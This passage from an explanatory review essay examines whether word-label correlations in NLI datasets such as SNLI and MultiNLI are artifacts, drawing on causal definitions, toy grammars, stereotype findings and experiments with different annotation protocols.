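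They extend the idea to common sense. People assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra, and that a statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large. These assumptions can be wrong, as when a small statue doesn't fit because the suitcase has compartments. But a listener who assumed nothing until the speaker had ruled out every exception could hardly follow a conversation. On this account, a listener has to work out the most probable context, and a dataset that removes all the usual associations doesn't help a model learn to do this.

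NLI depends on default assumptions more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. A sentence about dogs in a field contradicts one about pets on a couch only because readers assume that both describe the same scene, and a system without default assumptions would get many such labels wrong.

However, defaults matter most when there is no other information, and NLI examples include a premise. The argument therefore supports a model that uses an association when the premise leaves the question open, but not one that lets the association override the premise.

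Schwartz and Stanovsky recognise this danger. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could express delight or disappointment. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of analysing its decision all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They would have preferred the classifier to abstain or ask for more information.

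Balancing is also unlikely to remove much of a model's knowledge of the world. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that a dataset could balance out the general link between Biden and the presidency while keeping the link specific to 2022. They say that large models learn a great deal about the world from general text before task-specific training. Balancing a set of photo captions is unlikely to erase what a model learned from millions of web pages, such as the fact that elephants are tall. Their argument against balancing is stronger when a model learns mainly from the balanced dataset, or when a curator wants to balance the general text as well.

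### What counts as a fallback

The natural-property view does not apply to every regularity. Schwartz and Stanovsky count the link between "cat" and contradiction as a dataset artifact. They say that "not" might be called a genuine sign of contradiction, but they consider this distinction somewhat subjective and give no test for it. The idea of a fallback meaning suggests asking whether people who had never seen the dataset would share the expectation. "Cat" fails this test, because hearing the word gives nobody reason to suspect that the speaker is saying something false.

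Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) later found both kinds of cue in the same multiple-choice benchmarks. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, they gave 12 language models the answer options without the questions. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. To find out how the models did this, they classified 180 pieces of written reasoning by three of the models on ARC.

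Some of the reasoning was shallow. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In a question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options were found in a kitchen. This cue is similar to the "cat" cue, and it disappeared when Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When they guessed a question and chose the right option, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose the wrong option.

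The models may have seen some of these questions in training, and their written reasoning is only indirect evidence of how they reach an answer. Still, the results make it hard to argue that success without the full input always comes from a trivial trick. The results apply less to NLI, because four answer options reveal much more about a missing question than a hypothesis reveals about a missing premise.

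### The exception for stereotypes

Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social bias. A model that links certain jobs with one gender has learned a pattern that exists in text, but they want to discourage models from falling back on it. They don't object to balancing the data in such cases, though they doubt that balancing can remove the bias completely.

SNLI contains many such patterns. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, used pointwise mutual information to measure which hypothesis words were associated with which premise words. Neutral hypotheses were unusually likely to contain "gossip" or "husbands" when the premise mentioned women, and "engineers" when it mentioned men. One worker who read about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca wrote, as a neutral hypothesis, that they were terrorists.

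Workers never saw the photographs, so details like these came from their own assumptions. Rudinger and colleagues found that gender stereotypes seemed especially strong in neutral hypotheses and suggested that the instructions were the cause. A writer asked for a sentence that "might be true" is free to add whatever comes to mind. Balancing how often each word appears under each label would not remove these stereotypes, because "gossip" could occur equally often under all three labels and still appear mostly with women.

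The exception is reasonable, but it exposes a gap in the argument that the regularities are desirable. A stereotype is also a default that people apply when the context doesn't specify otherwise, so the theory of fallback meanings can't by itself explain why a model should learn that elephants are tall but not that women gossip. Some stereotypes are false, and curators can reject them for that reason. Others reflect real differences in who does which job, and the objection to those is that using them harms people. Accepting the exception therefore means accepting that a correlation can be natural and still should be removed.

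Machine-learning researchers already judge correlations by several standards. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% used the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, a correlation that is not causal. In 44% of the papers, the concern was that a correlation might not hold in new data, and in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task. Harm came up in 28%, and 18% invoked the idea that a model should use the cues a person would use. Schwartz and Stanovsky mostly rely on this last standard, but for stereotypes they switch to harm.

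### Language as people use it

Another defence of natural regularities is that a model of language use should reflect how people actually use language, whether or not the regularities help anyone understand a text. Goldberg (2021) argued this in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, a response to a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the risks of large language models. Goldberg took them to want models that reflect the world as they think it should be. But a model trained on text without slurs could not recognise abusive text, and scholars who study a society through its writings need a model that preserves that society's prejudices. Goldberg thought both kinds of model could be valid, depending on the purpose.

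The dispute was about slurs and stereotypes in the text used to train general language models. If the principle also applies to NLI, researchers should leave the link between "not" and contradiction as strong as it is in ordinary use.

Rogers calls Goldberg's argument "completely valid" for research into language or society, where altering a representative sample would defeat the purpose. But most researchers in the field want to build systems that perform tasks, and a natural sample may be poorly suited to that. Many of the questions people ask in daily life are about the time and the weather, so a representative sample would be poor training data for a system meant to answer a wide range of questions.

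She also disputes the idea that leaving data alone is neutral. Text that is easy to collect still comes from particular people, and using it is "also a choice". For example, a collection of British English recorded only in London would misrepresent the rest of the country even if nobody edited a word. A commenter on Goldberg's post agreed that a model of language should reflect actual use but similarly doubted that unfiltered web text does.

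Even a perfect sample of text would not contain all the default assumptions readers need, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. In slides on bias in text, Rudinger (2017) summarises earlier work on this problem, known as reporting bias. Children learn before they can talk that an object can't be in two places at once, but few writers mention it. How often something appears in text is therefore an unreliable guide to how strongly readers assume it.

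SNLI is further from ordinary language use than web text. About a third of its hypotheses are captions that workers wrote to be false, which few people do outside an annotation task. Researchers can therefore defend a pattern in SNLI by appealing to actual use only if they have separate evidence that the pattern exists elsewhere. Linguists have some evidence of this kind for negation.

### Negation as denial

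A statement and its negation are symmetric in logic but not in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), people typically use a negative sentence to deny something that someone has said or at least considered, whereas an affirmative sentence can introduce a new idea. "My wife is not pregnant" is an odd remark unless there was some reason to think that she might be. But people can also deny something without a negative word, and a negative clause that begins with "if" denies nothing.

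Reading experiments give this account some support. People usually take longer to read negative sentences than affirmative ones, but the right context can reduce or remove the difference. In four experiments in *Contrary to Expectations* (Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup, 2021), adding a phrase such as "Contrary to expectations" before "John hasn't eaten the soup" did not reduce the extra time. In a fifth, the text first stated that John's parents expected him to eat the soup, and the extra time disappeared. In a sixth, the short phrases did help when they were part of a longer story. So negation is easier to understand when readers know what it denies, but merely signalling that something was unexpected is not always enough.

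The Flickr30k photo captions behind SNLI show the same tendency. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) reports negations in only 0.56% of captions. More than half of these negations mention the absence of something one would expect to see, most often a shirt. For most images with a negation, only one of the five writers used one, so writers differ in which absences they think worth mentioning. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports negations in Dutch and German captions too. Writers in all three languages used one for a photograph of a man with two prosthetic legs.

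This account makes the link between negation and contradiction in NLI less surprising. The premise gives the writer a statement to respond to. A negative sentence is a natural way to deny that statement, and a denial contradicts the premise. To that extent, the link comes from how people use negation rather than from a peculiarity of SNLI.

But the same account doesn't make negation a general sign of falsehood. "A man without a shirt playing tennis" was a true description of its photograph. The sentence contradicts a premise that says the man is wearing a shirt, is entailed by one that says he is bare-chested, and is neutral if the premise mentions only the tennis. A reader who understands negation will therefore check what the sentence denies against the premise.

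Ordinary usage also can't account for how often some negative words appear in SNLI. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found "nobody" only once in Flickr30k's roughly 160,000 captions. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in about 549,000 training hypotheses. At that rate, Flickr30k would contain it about 520 times. The original caption writers only had to describe a photograph, while SNLI's workers were given a statement and asked to write something false. Both groups may have used negation in the ordinary way, to deny what someone might otherwise believe, but SNLI's task gave its workers far more occasions to do so.

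## The case for sorting regularities by their effect on the label

In reviews written by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with praise, and Gardner and colleagues would call both correlations spurious. Eisenstein points out two differences between them. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who think "amazing" is an insult. And in "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. On the causal-role view, calling a correlation spurious is not very informative unless one also specifies how the feature affects the label.

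A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense, meaning not causal, can still be useful. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is stable, so someone could use the brightness of the sky to predict tides. Schwartz and Stanovsky list three other meanings that language researchers give "spurious": a correlation that exists for no apparent reason, one that fails in new contexts, and any correlation between a single word and a label. The link between "amazing" and praise is spurious under the third of these meanings but not the first.

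The causal-role view relies on the idea of counterfactual invariance. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature, with everything else fixed, never changes the correct label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a matching property for models. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some attribute Z, such as the food under review, had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

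f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If the correct label doesn't depend on the food, the model's prediction shouldn't either.

### A grammar for restaurant reviews

Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to compare this idea with Gardner and colleagues' condition that no single word should predict the label. Every review has a target, a copula (a linking verb such as "was") and an adjective, as in "the pizza / was / great". By construction, the sentiment depends only on the copula and the adjective, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it.

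The grammar first picks a food and a sentiment together. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly they are linked:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

It then picks the wording. Eisenstein allows many words of each kind, but one of each is enough for the calculations here.

| Sentiment | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
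| Positive | was great | β₊ |
| Positive | wasn't awful | 1 − β₊ |
| Negative | was awful | β₋ |
| Negative | wasn't great | 1 − β₋ |

Each of the three parts of the sentence can become correlated with sentiment for a different reason. The target becomes correlated through the reviewers' taste. Half of all reviews are about pizza, and a fraction (1 + α)/2 of those are positive. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts positive sentiment. The correlation disappears only when α = 0.

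The copula predicts sentiment if reviewers negate more often in one kind of review than in the other. The positive share of reviews with "wasn't" is

p(positive | wasn't) = (1 − β₊) / [(1 − β₊) + (1 − β₋)]

Suppose polite reviewers write "wasn't great" in 20% of negative reviews, but "wasn't awful" in only 5% of positive ones. Then only 20% of reviews with "wasn't" are positive. To remove this correlation, β₊ has to equal β₋.

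The adjective is the hardest to balance. The positive share of reviews with "great" is

p(positive | great) = β₊ / [β₊ + (1 − β₋)]

This equals one half only if β₊ = 1 − β₋, that is, if satisfied customers write "was great" exactly as often as dissatisfied ones write "wasn't great". The copula also requires β₊ = β₋, so both must equal 1/2. Words therefore carry no information about sentiment only if α = 0 and both satisfied and dissatisfied customers negate exactly half of their sentences.

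| β₊ | β₋ | Positive share with "great" | Positive share with "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The first row describes reviewers with no bias in any ordinary sense, who use negation in 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. "Great" appears in 900 of 1,000 positive reviews and 100 of 1,000 negative ones, so it predicts a positive label 90% of the time. The reviewers discarded no drafts and simply prefer to say things directly, as most people do. But someone who applied Gardner and colleagues' rejection model would set 1/(2 − r) equal to 0.9 and wrongly conclude that the reviewers had discarded 89% of their negative drafts containing "great". In the third row "great" is balanced, but only because dissatisfied customers write "wasn't great" nine times out of ten, so "wasn't" now predicts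 a negative label.

Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues were too quick to blame annotator bias. A larger grammar would add more such conditions, so a dataset in which no word is informative should be extremely rare. But the toy grammar doesn't show that any particular correlation in SNLI is free of annotator bias, because the size of the correlation depends on how often people negate, which has to be measured from data.

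### Why neither property implies the other

A word can predict the label even though the label is invariant to it. With α = 0.6, "pizza" predicts praise, although changing the food would not change the sentiment of any review. Eisenstein regards such features as the ones to remove.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it. In the last row of the table, neither "great" nor "wasn't" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either word reverses the sentiment of every review.

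A feature can have one of these properties without the other because informativeness depends only on how often words and labels occur together, while invariance depends on what would happen if someone changed a given text. No dataset records that directly, so Veitch and colleagues consider it impossible to check counterfactual invariance from observed data alone. In a causal sense, then, a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious, but correlation is not enough. Eisenstein recommends that dataset builders focus on features that predict the label and could change without affecting it.

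One argument for this priority is that word frequencies vary more between kinds of text than word meanings do. In a town that prefers sushi, α is negative, and a model that learned to rely on "pizza" will do worse than chance with it, but "great" will still be a word of praise. A feature's causal role is therefore a reason to use it, though not alone, because how well "great" predicts sentiment also depends on how often reviewers negate it. If reviewers in the new town negate 40% of their sentences instead of 10%, a model that looks only at "great" or "awful" drops from 90% accuracy to 60%, while one that combines the adjective with the copula is right every time in both towns.

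Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. The word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but they don't call its link to the label spurious, because the word directly affects the label.

Neither property captures another common intuition, that "great" expresses sentiment while "wasn't" only reverses it. In the toy grammar, both words affect the label and can be balanced in the same way. Researchers who object to linking negation with contradiction but not to linking "great" with praise therefore need a further argument. For example, Eisenstein suggests preferring models in which each feature directly informs only a few tasks. "Great" would matter mainly for sentiment, while negation reverses meaning in every task and so shouldn't point to a particular label in any of them.

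### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to features that researchers had already called spurious, such as a director's name in a film review and "not" in NLI. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name. Given a premise about a differential that compounds to a large sum over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but if "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label should be. A model should therefore ignore the director's name but use the "not".

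To make the distinction precise, they borrow two quantities from the study of causes. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain these with an exposure and a disease. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. Joshi and colleagues replace the exposure with a feature of a text and the disease with a label. Let X_i be the feature, C the rest of the text, and Y(X_i = x) the label the text would have if the feature were set to x. Then

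PN = p( Y(X_i ≠ x) ≠ y | X_i = x, C, Y = y )

PS = p( Y(X_i = x) = y | X_i ≠ x, C, Y ≠ y )

For a text that has both the feature and the label, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label changes if the feature is replaced with a random word that fits the context. For a text that has neither, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. Both depend on the context, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. They call a feature irrelevant if both averages are low, and necessary if PN is high but PS is low.

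Individual examples can differ from the averages. If the premise is "The woman was happy" and the hypothesis has her angrily remark "This will not work!", deleting "not" makes little difference to the label, because her anger already contradicts the premise. A film title normally doesn't affect the sentiment of a review, but it does when the review says another film was on a level with *Titanic*.

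A longer example concerns word overlap, which is associated with entailment. The premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor."

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. (original) | Entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |

Of the four rewritten hypotheses, only the one that keeps the meaning retains the label. A random replacement is unlikely to be a synonym, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has a high PN for entailment. Its PS is limited because many hypotheses repeat the premise's words without following from it.

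They also had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples, then labelled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. If each figure rests on 20 examples, the true value for negation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish negation from punctuation, but not from overlap.

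In later experiments they found that methods for removing a feature's influence on a model work differently for irrelevant and necessary features.

### Almost everything is spurious under the strict definition

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency, so any feature that is less than fully sufficient is spurious to some degree. They admit that this may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature in language. Taken literally, the definition leads to Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that every single-word correlation is spurious. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice, but give no threshold.

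The formula also doesn't quite capture the paper's idea that a non-spurious feature must be sufficient in every context, because PS covers only texts that lack the feature and have a different label. In the toy grammar, every positive review without "wasn't" contains "was great", and adding "wasn't" makes each one negative. "Wasn't" therefore has a PS of 1 for negative sentiment and a spuriousness of 0, even though "wasn't awful" is positive.

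With three labels, the PS of "not" for contradiction depends on the mix of examples. Suppose adding "not" turns every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction and leaves every neutral one neutral. If entailed and neutral hypotheses are equally common, the PS is one half, which is neither clearly high nor low. Necessity is the more useful of the two measures because it distinguishes "not" from the director's name.

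### Both causes at once

A feature can be linked to a label because something else influences both. For example, when a search engine returns mostly positive reviews of famous films, "Titanic" becomes associated with praise. A feature can also be linked to a label because it changes the label. Joshi and colleagues stress that both often happen together, and give negation in NLI as an example. Adding "not" changes what a hypothesis claims, so it affects the correct label, but crowdworkers also tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction.

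Word counts don't measure how much of the correlation between negation and contradiction in SNLI comes from meaning and how much comes from annotators' habits, so deciding that negation is a necessary feature doesn't settle whether the correlation is acceptable.

Researchers who share the causal approach describe this correlation differently. Feder and colleagues call it spurious because it appears in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. Joshi and colleagues say a model has to use negation. These positions are compatible if the complaint is about how strong the correlation is in SNLI, not about models paying attention to negation.

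The order in which people created the data is a further complication. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) treats whatever came first as the cause, provided the other part was based on it. The text therefore causes the label when annotators label existing texts, but the label causes the text when writers start with a label. By this rule, the label mostly causes the text in SNLI, although for the pairs that other workers relabelled, the final label also depends on how those workers read the text.

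In both Eisenstein's grammar and Joshi and colleagues' formulas, the text is the cause of the label. This is reasonable for the meaning of a sentence, since one can always ask how a reader would label an edited version. It is wrong for the workers' habits, because there the label influenced the text.

The causal direction between text and label also matters in practice. Veitch and colleagues show that if the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the unwanted attribute among texts with the same true label. Such a model can predict praise more often for pizza if pizza reviews really are more positive. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the attribute with the label, the predictions must be independent of the attribute overall, so the model cannot predict praise more often for pizza. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and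 training a model to meet the wrong one can discard useful information.

### Which edit counts as changing the feature?

All of these definitions assume that we know what it means to change a feature, but this is often unclear for words in a sentence. For example, the premise "A man plays a guitar" and the hypothesis "A tall man plays a guitar" form a neutral pair. Deleting "tall" turns the pair into an entailment, which makes the word look necessary to the label, but replacing it with "young" leaves the pair neutral, which makes it look irrelevant.

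"Cat" raises the same problem. For a premise about three dogs racing, "Three cats race on a track" is a contradiction, and changing "cats" to "dogs" makes it an entailment. The label therefore depends on "cat", yet even Schwartz and Stanovsky count this word's correlation with contradiction as an artifact. Nearly every content word in a hypothesis can affect whether the hypothesis follows. When Joshi and colleagues needed a clearly irrelevant feature for their NLI experiments, they created one by adding two exclamation marks to some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. For SNLI's best-known artifacts, asking whether a word affects the label at all rarely separates good correlations from bad ones, so it is more useful to ask how much of the correlation that effect explains.

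Overlap is harder still, because changing it means changing words. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the example about the doctor reduces both the overlap and the match in meaning. The hypothesis with "an actor" has slightly less overlap but the same label, which suggests that meaning, not overlap, was responsible for the label. Feder and colleagues describe the general difficulty that causal estimates become unreliable if a treatment comes in several versions with different effects. They also mention converting American English into British English, where "colors" should become "colours" but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament".

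*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses edits meant to preserve the label. It defines an artifact purely by correlation, as any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label. One language model rewrites an example to remove the attribute while keeping the relationship between premise and hypothesis, and another rejects rewrites that change that relationship. For example, "The man is not asleep" could become "The man is awake". Edits like this make negation look dispensable, whereas Joshi and colleagues' random replacements changed the label about 80% of the time. Both results can be correct, because the label depends on the denial that "not" expresses, which other wording can often express too.

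### What it costs to find out

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that estimating PN and PS takes a lot of work, because a person has to at least read the altered examples. They argue that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell whether the values are high or low. Their argument is plausible for a director's name, but less so for the thousands of weak word associations in SNLI.

Ordinary counts can't replace this work. Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone don't determine either probability, although they sometimes narrow the range. When no third factor influences both the feature and the label, PN is at least

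[ p(y | x) − p(y | x′) ] / p(y | x)

where x means that the feature is present and x′ that it is absent. In the toy grammar, the true PN of "great" for positive sentiment is 1, since replacing it with "awful" always reverses the label. If reviewers negate 10% of the time, the bound is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.89, which is close to the truth. If they negate half the time, it is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0, and the counts allow any value from 0 to 1. So the counts are least informative about a word's causal role in exactly the dataset that Gardner and colleagues would consider ideal.

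An exact figure also requires assuming that adding the feature never changes the label from y to another. Negation violates this assumption because it makes "was great" negative and "was awful" positive.

The same property limits a proposal by Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*. They object to making models ignore every suspicious feature. For example, a score such as "8/10" in a film review is misleading if the rest of the review is hostile, but it helps when the text is ambiguous. They therefore estimate a feature's average effect on the label and train the model to give it that much weight. This suits a score, which nearly always pushes the label in one direction. But in a toy grammar with equally many "great" and "awful" reviews, "wasn't" has an average effect of zero, because it turns as many reviews positive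 as negative. A model trained to match that average could ignore negation.

Language models have greatly reduced the human work needed to make these edits. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline finds, rewrites and checks examples without human annotators. Someone or something must still judge whether the label holds after each edit, and in this pipeline a model does so. If that model had the same weaknesses as the one under test, it could approve faulty edits. Edits may also create new patterns. Feder and colleagues warn that people or programs asked to rewrite NLI examples without negation may adopt some other shortcut.

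The analyst also has to decide which features ought not to matter. Veitch and colleagues call whether a dependence is spurious "a problem-specific judgement". Using a film's genre to predict its rating may be sensible in one application and not in another. Eisenstein thinks such judgements can't be avoided and suggests working with partial causal models, which specify a few invariances without describing a whole language. For example, the sentiment of a film review shouldn't change when the actors' names do, even if some actors appear mostly in good films.

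### What the other two views can accept

Supporters of removal can accept that some correlations are more urgent to remove than others. A feature that predicts the label but never affects it is a defect by both their standard and the causal one, so they can remove it first without changing their position. Gardner and colleagues already draw this kind of distinction by making an exception for "have" followed by "of". Supporters of removal can also agree that a model should use "not", provided it doesn't rely on "not" alone. They then disagree with the causal-role view mainly about test design, since a researcher can balance negation across labels without believing that it is irrelevant.

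The toy grammar supports the natural-property view because its informative words result from ordinary ways of speaking. Changing "not" can change the correct label, which also supports the view and partly answers whether the word is a genuine feature, a question Schwartz and Stanovsky left to intuition. But this justifies using the word together with its context, not guessing contradiction whenever it appears. Nor does it justify using correlations that come only from who wrote the data.

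Fallback meanings fit less easily into the causal scheme. In Eisenstein's grammar, the copula and adjective always determine the sentiment, so a reader never needs a default. Bansal and Sharma's review with a score of "8/10" is closer to what Schwartz and Stanovsky have in mind, because the score helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous.

Stereotypes, for which Schwartz and Stanovsky had to make an exception, are easier to handle. With counterfactual invariance, a researcher can require that changing a person's gender leave the prediction unchanged, regardless of the correlation in the data. Bansal and Sharma let the user set a feature's effect to zero for fairness, even when the estimated effect is larger. The reason for doing so is still ethical and cannot come from a causal analysis of the text.

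## Whether the regularities come from the instructions or from language

SNLI's word counts alone can't show how much of the link between negation and contradiction comes from meaning and how much from the workers' habits, but other data can help. If the link comes from language, it should also appear between sentences that nobody wrote to fit a label. If it comes from the instructions, it should weaken when the instructions change.

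### The sample answer

Every SNLI worker saw the same sample answer, three captions about dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues point out that it contains several of the patterns they found in the dataset, and conclude that it "likely primed the annotators". The sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", replaces "dogs" with a vaguer word, drops the number and mentions the setting. "Outdoors" and "animal" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The sample neutral caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as many neutral hypotheses do.

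The sample contradiction has the pets sitting on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that "couch" occurs 477 times in a sample of about 134,000 SNLI training pairs, and that 81% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions.

This resemblance doesn't prove that the example caused the patterns. Someone who has to write a different but true caption for a picture of a dog may well choose "animal" without any prompting, and Gururangan and colleagues note that "outdoors" is typical of personal photos. The example also can't directly explain the best-known cues for contradiction, such as negative words, cats and sleeping, because it contains none of them.

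In MultiNLI, whose premises aren't photo captions, "outdoors" and "animal" are no longer among the top words for entailment, but vague words such as "some" and "something" are, and "no" and "never" are still associated with contradiction. So the sample answer may have supplied some of SNLI's vocabulary, but the habits of making the premise vaguer and of negating it probably have a broader cause.

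### Personal habits and shared habits

Individual workers may also have had their own writing habits. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, once on the text alone and once with a code identifying each example's writer. MultiNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so the code alone does not reveal the label. It can help only if the model has learned how that worker writes hypotheses for each label.

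The code raised accuracy on MultiNLI from 82.9% to 84.5% and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2% to 56.4%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA also rose, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples by writers they had left out of the training data. In OpenBookQA, accuracy on five groups of new writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. In MultiNLI, accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

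A low score on a new writer's examples could also mean that those examples are hard. To check this, the researchers moved up to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in the two question-answering datasets but barely changed in MultiNLI. The number of writers may explain the difference. OpenBookQA had 84 writers, one of whom produced 24% of the examples, while MultiNLI had 380, and the most productive wrote less than 10% of the examples.

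Personal habits therefore explain little of how a classifier can use MultiNLI's hypotheses alone to beat guessing the most common label by about 18 points. Most of that advantage must come from habits that many workers share. This fits Gardner and colleagues' expectation that individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large group, but it doesn't show whether workers share habits because they read the same instructions or because they speak the same language.

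### Changing how people write the hypotheses

If the instructions matter, different instructions should produce different patterns. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tested this in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, using 19 professional annotators and premises from Wikipedia. The annotators produced 8,500 training examples under each of five protocols.

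In the baseline, as in MultiNLI, annotators read one sentence and filled in an empty text box for each label. In another version, they read a whole paragraph instead. In two more, the boxes already contained text that they could edit, either a copy of the premise or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. In the last version, they read two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. This version had no neutral examples. The table gives the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone.

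| How annotators produced the hypothesis | Number of labels | Hypothesis alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it after reading one sentence | 3 | 57.9 |
| Wrote it after reading a paragraph | 3 | 48.3 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 3 | 45.1 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 3 | 40.4 |
| Wrote it to fit one of two premises | 2 | 56.9 |

Guessing among three equally common labels gives about 33%, so editing a copy of the premise removed about 70% of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Careless labelling can't explain this, because the accuracy of a model that read both sentences fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%. The result for the paragraph version is less clear, because the model that read both sentences also did worse there, at 78.3%. The last version has only two labels, so guessing would give about 50%. A MultiNLI sample of the same size, also restricted to two labels, gave 62.4%.

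The link between negation and contradiction weakened too. In the baseline, 231 of the 255 hypotheses with "never" were contradictions. When annotators edited the premise, no negative word was among the four most strongly associated with a label, and only 56% of the occurrences of the top word, "years", were in neutral examples. An annotator who can edit the premise may only need to replace a word to contradict it, rather than write a denial from scratch. One annotator contradicted a sentence about promoting a right by changing "promote" to "demote".

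Part of this drop may come from negations that were already in the premise. If the premise contains "never", all three boxes contain it from the start, and it may well remain in one hypothesis of each label. This weakens the link between negation and contradiction even if annotators who add a negation still do so mainly for contradictions. The published counts don't separate the words that annotators added from those already in the box.

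Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, still had workers write hypotheses from scratch but tried to correct patterns as they appeared. Three groups of workers wrote hypotheses for premises from the magazine *Slate* over five weekly rounds. One group followed a procedure like MultiNLI's. For the other two, linguists examined the data after each round and banned several words that had become typical of a label. Workers in these two groups also earned small bonuses for harder examples, such as a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. One of the two groups could discuss the task with the linguists in a chatroom.

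As the data grew, a classifier given only the hypotheses improved in all three groups, but less in the two that the linguists supervised. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The average association between words and labels rose in the unsupervised group and fell in the other two. The classifier still beat chance in every group, because banning the strongest cues left enough weaker ones for it to use.

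Length didn't vary with the label in any of the three groups, including the unsupervised one. Asking people to write sentences for a given label therefore doesn't inevitably produce the length cue found in SNLI.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the details of the task affect the strength of the patterns. But Parrish and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues varied only how people wrote hypotheses for assigned labels. They didn't test what happens when people write hypotheses without being assigned a label.

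### Language models in the workers' place

One explanation for SNLI's artifacts is that its workers were in a hurry and used whatever shortcuts came to mind. Proebsting and Poliak replaced the workers with language models, which don't get tired or bored. They gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They also tried PaLM 2 but dropped it because they disagreed with too many of its labels. In a sample of 300 pairs per model, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI.

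They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses from each source. An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy for every combination of training and test data:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI (%) | Tested on Llama 2 (%) | Tested on Mistral (%) | Tested on GPT-4 (%) |
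|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
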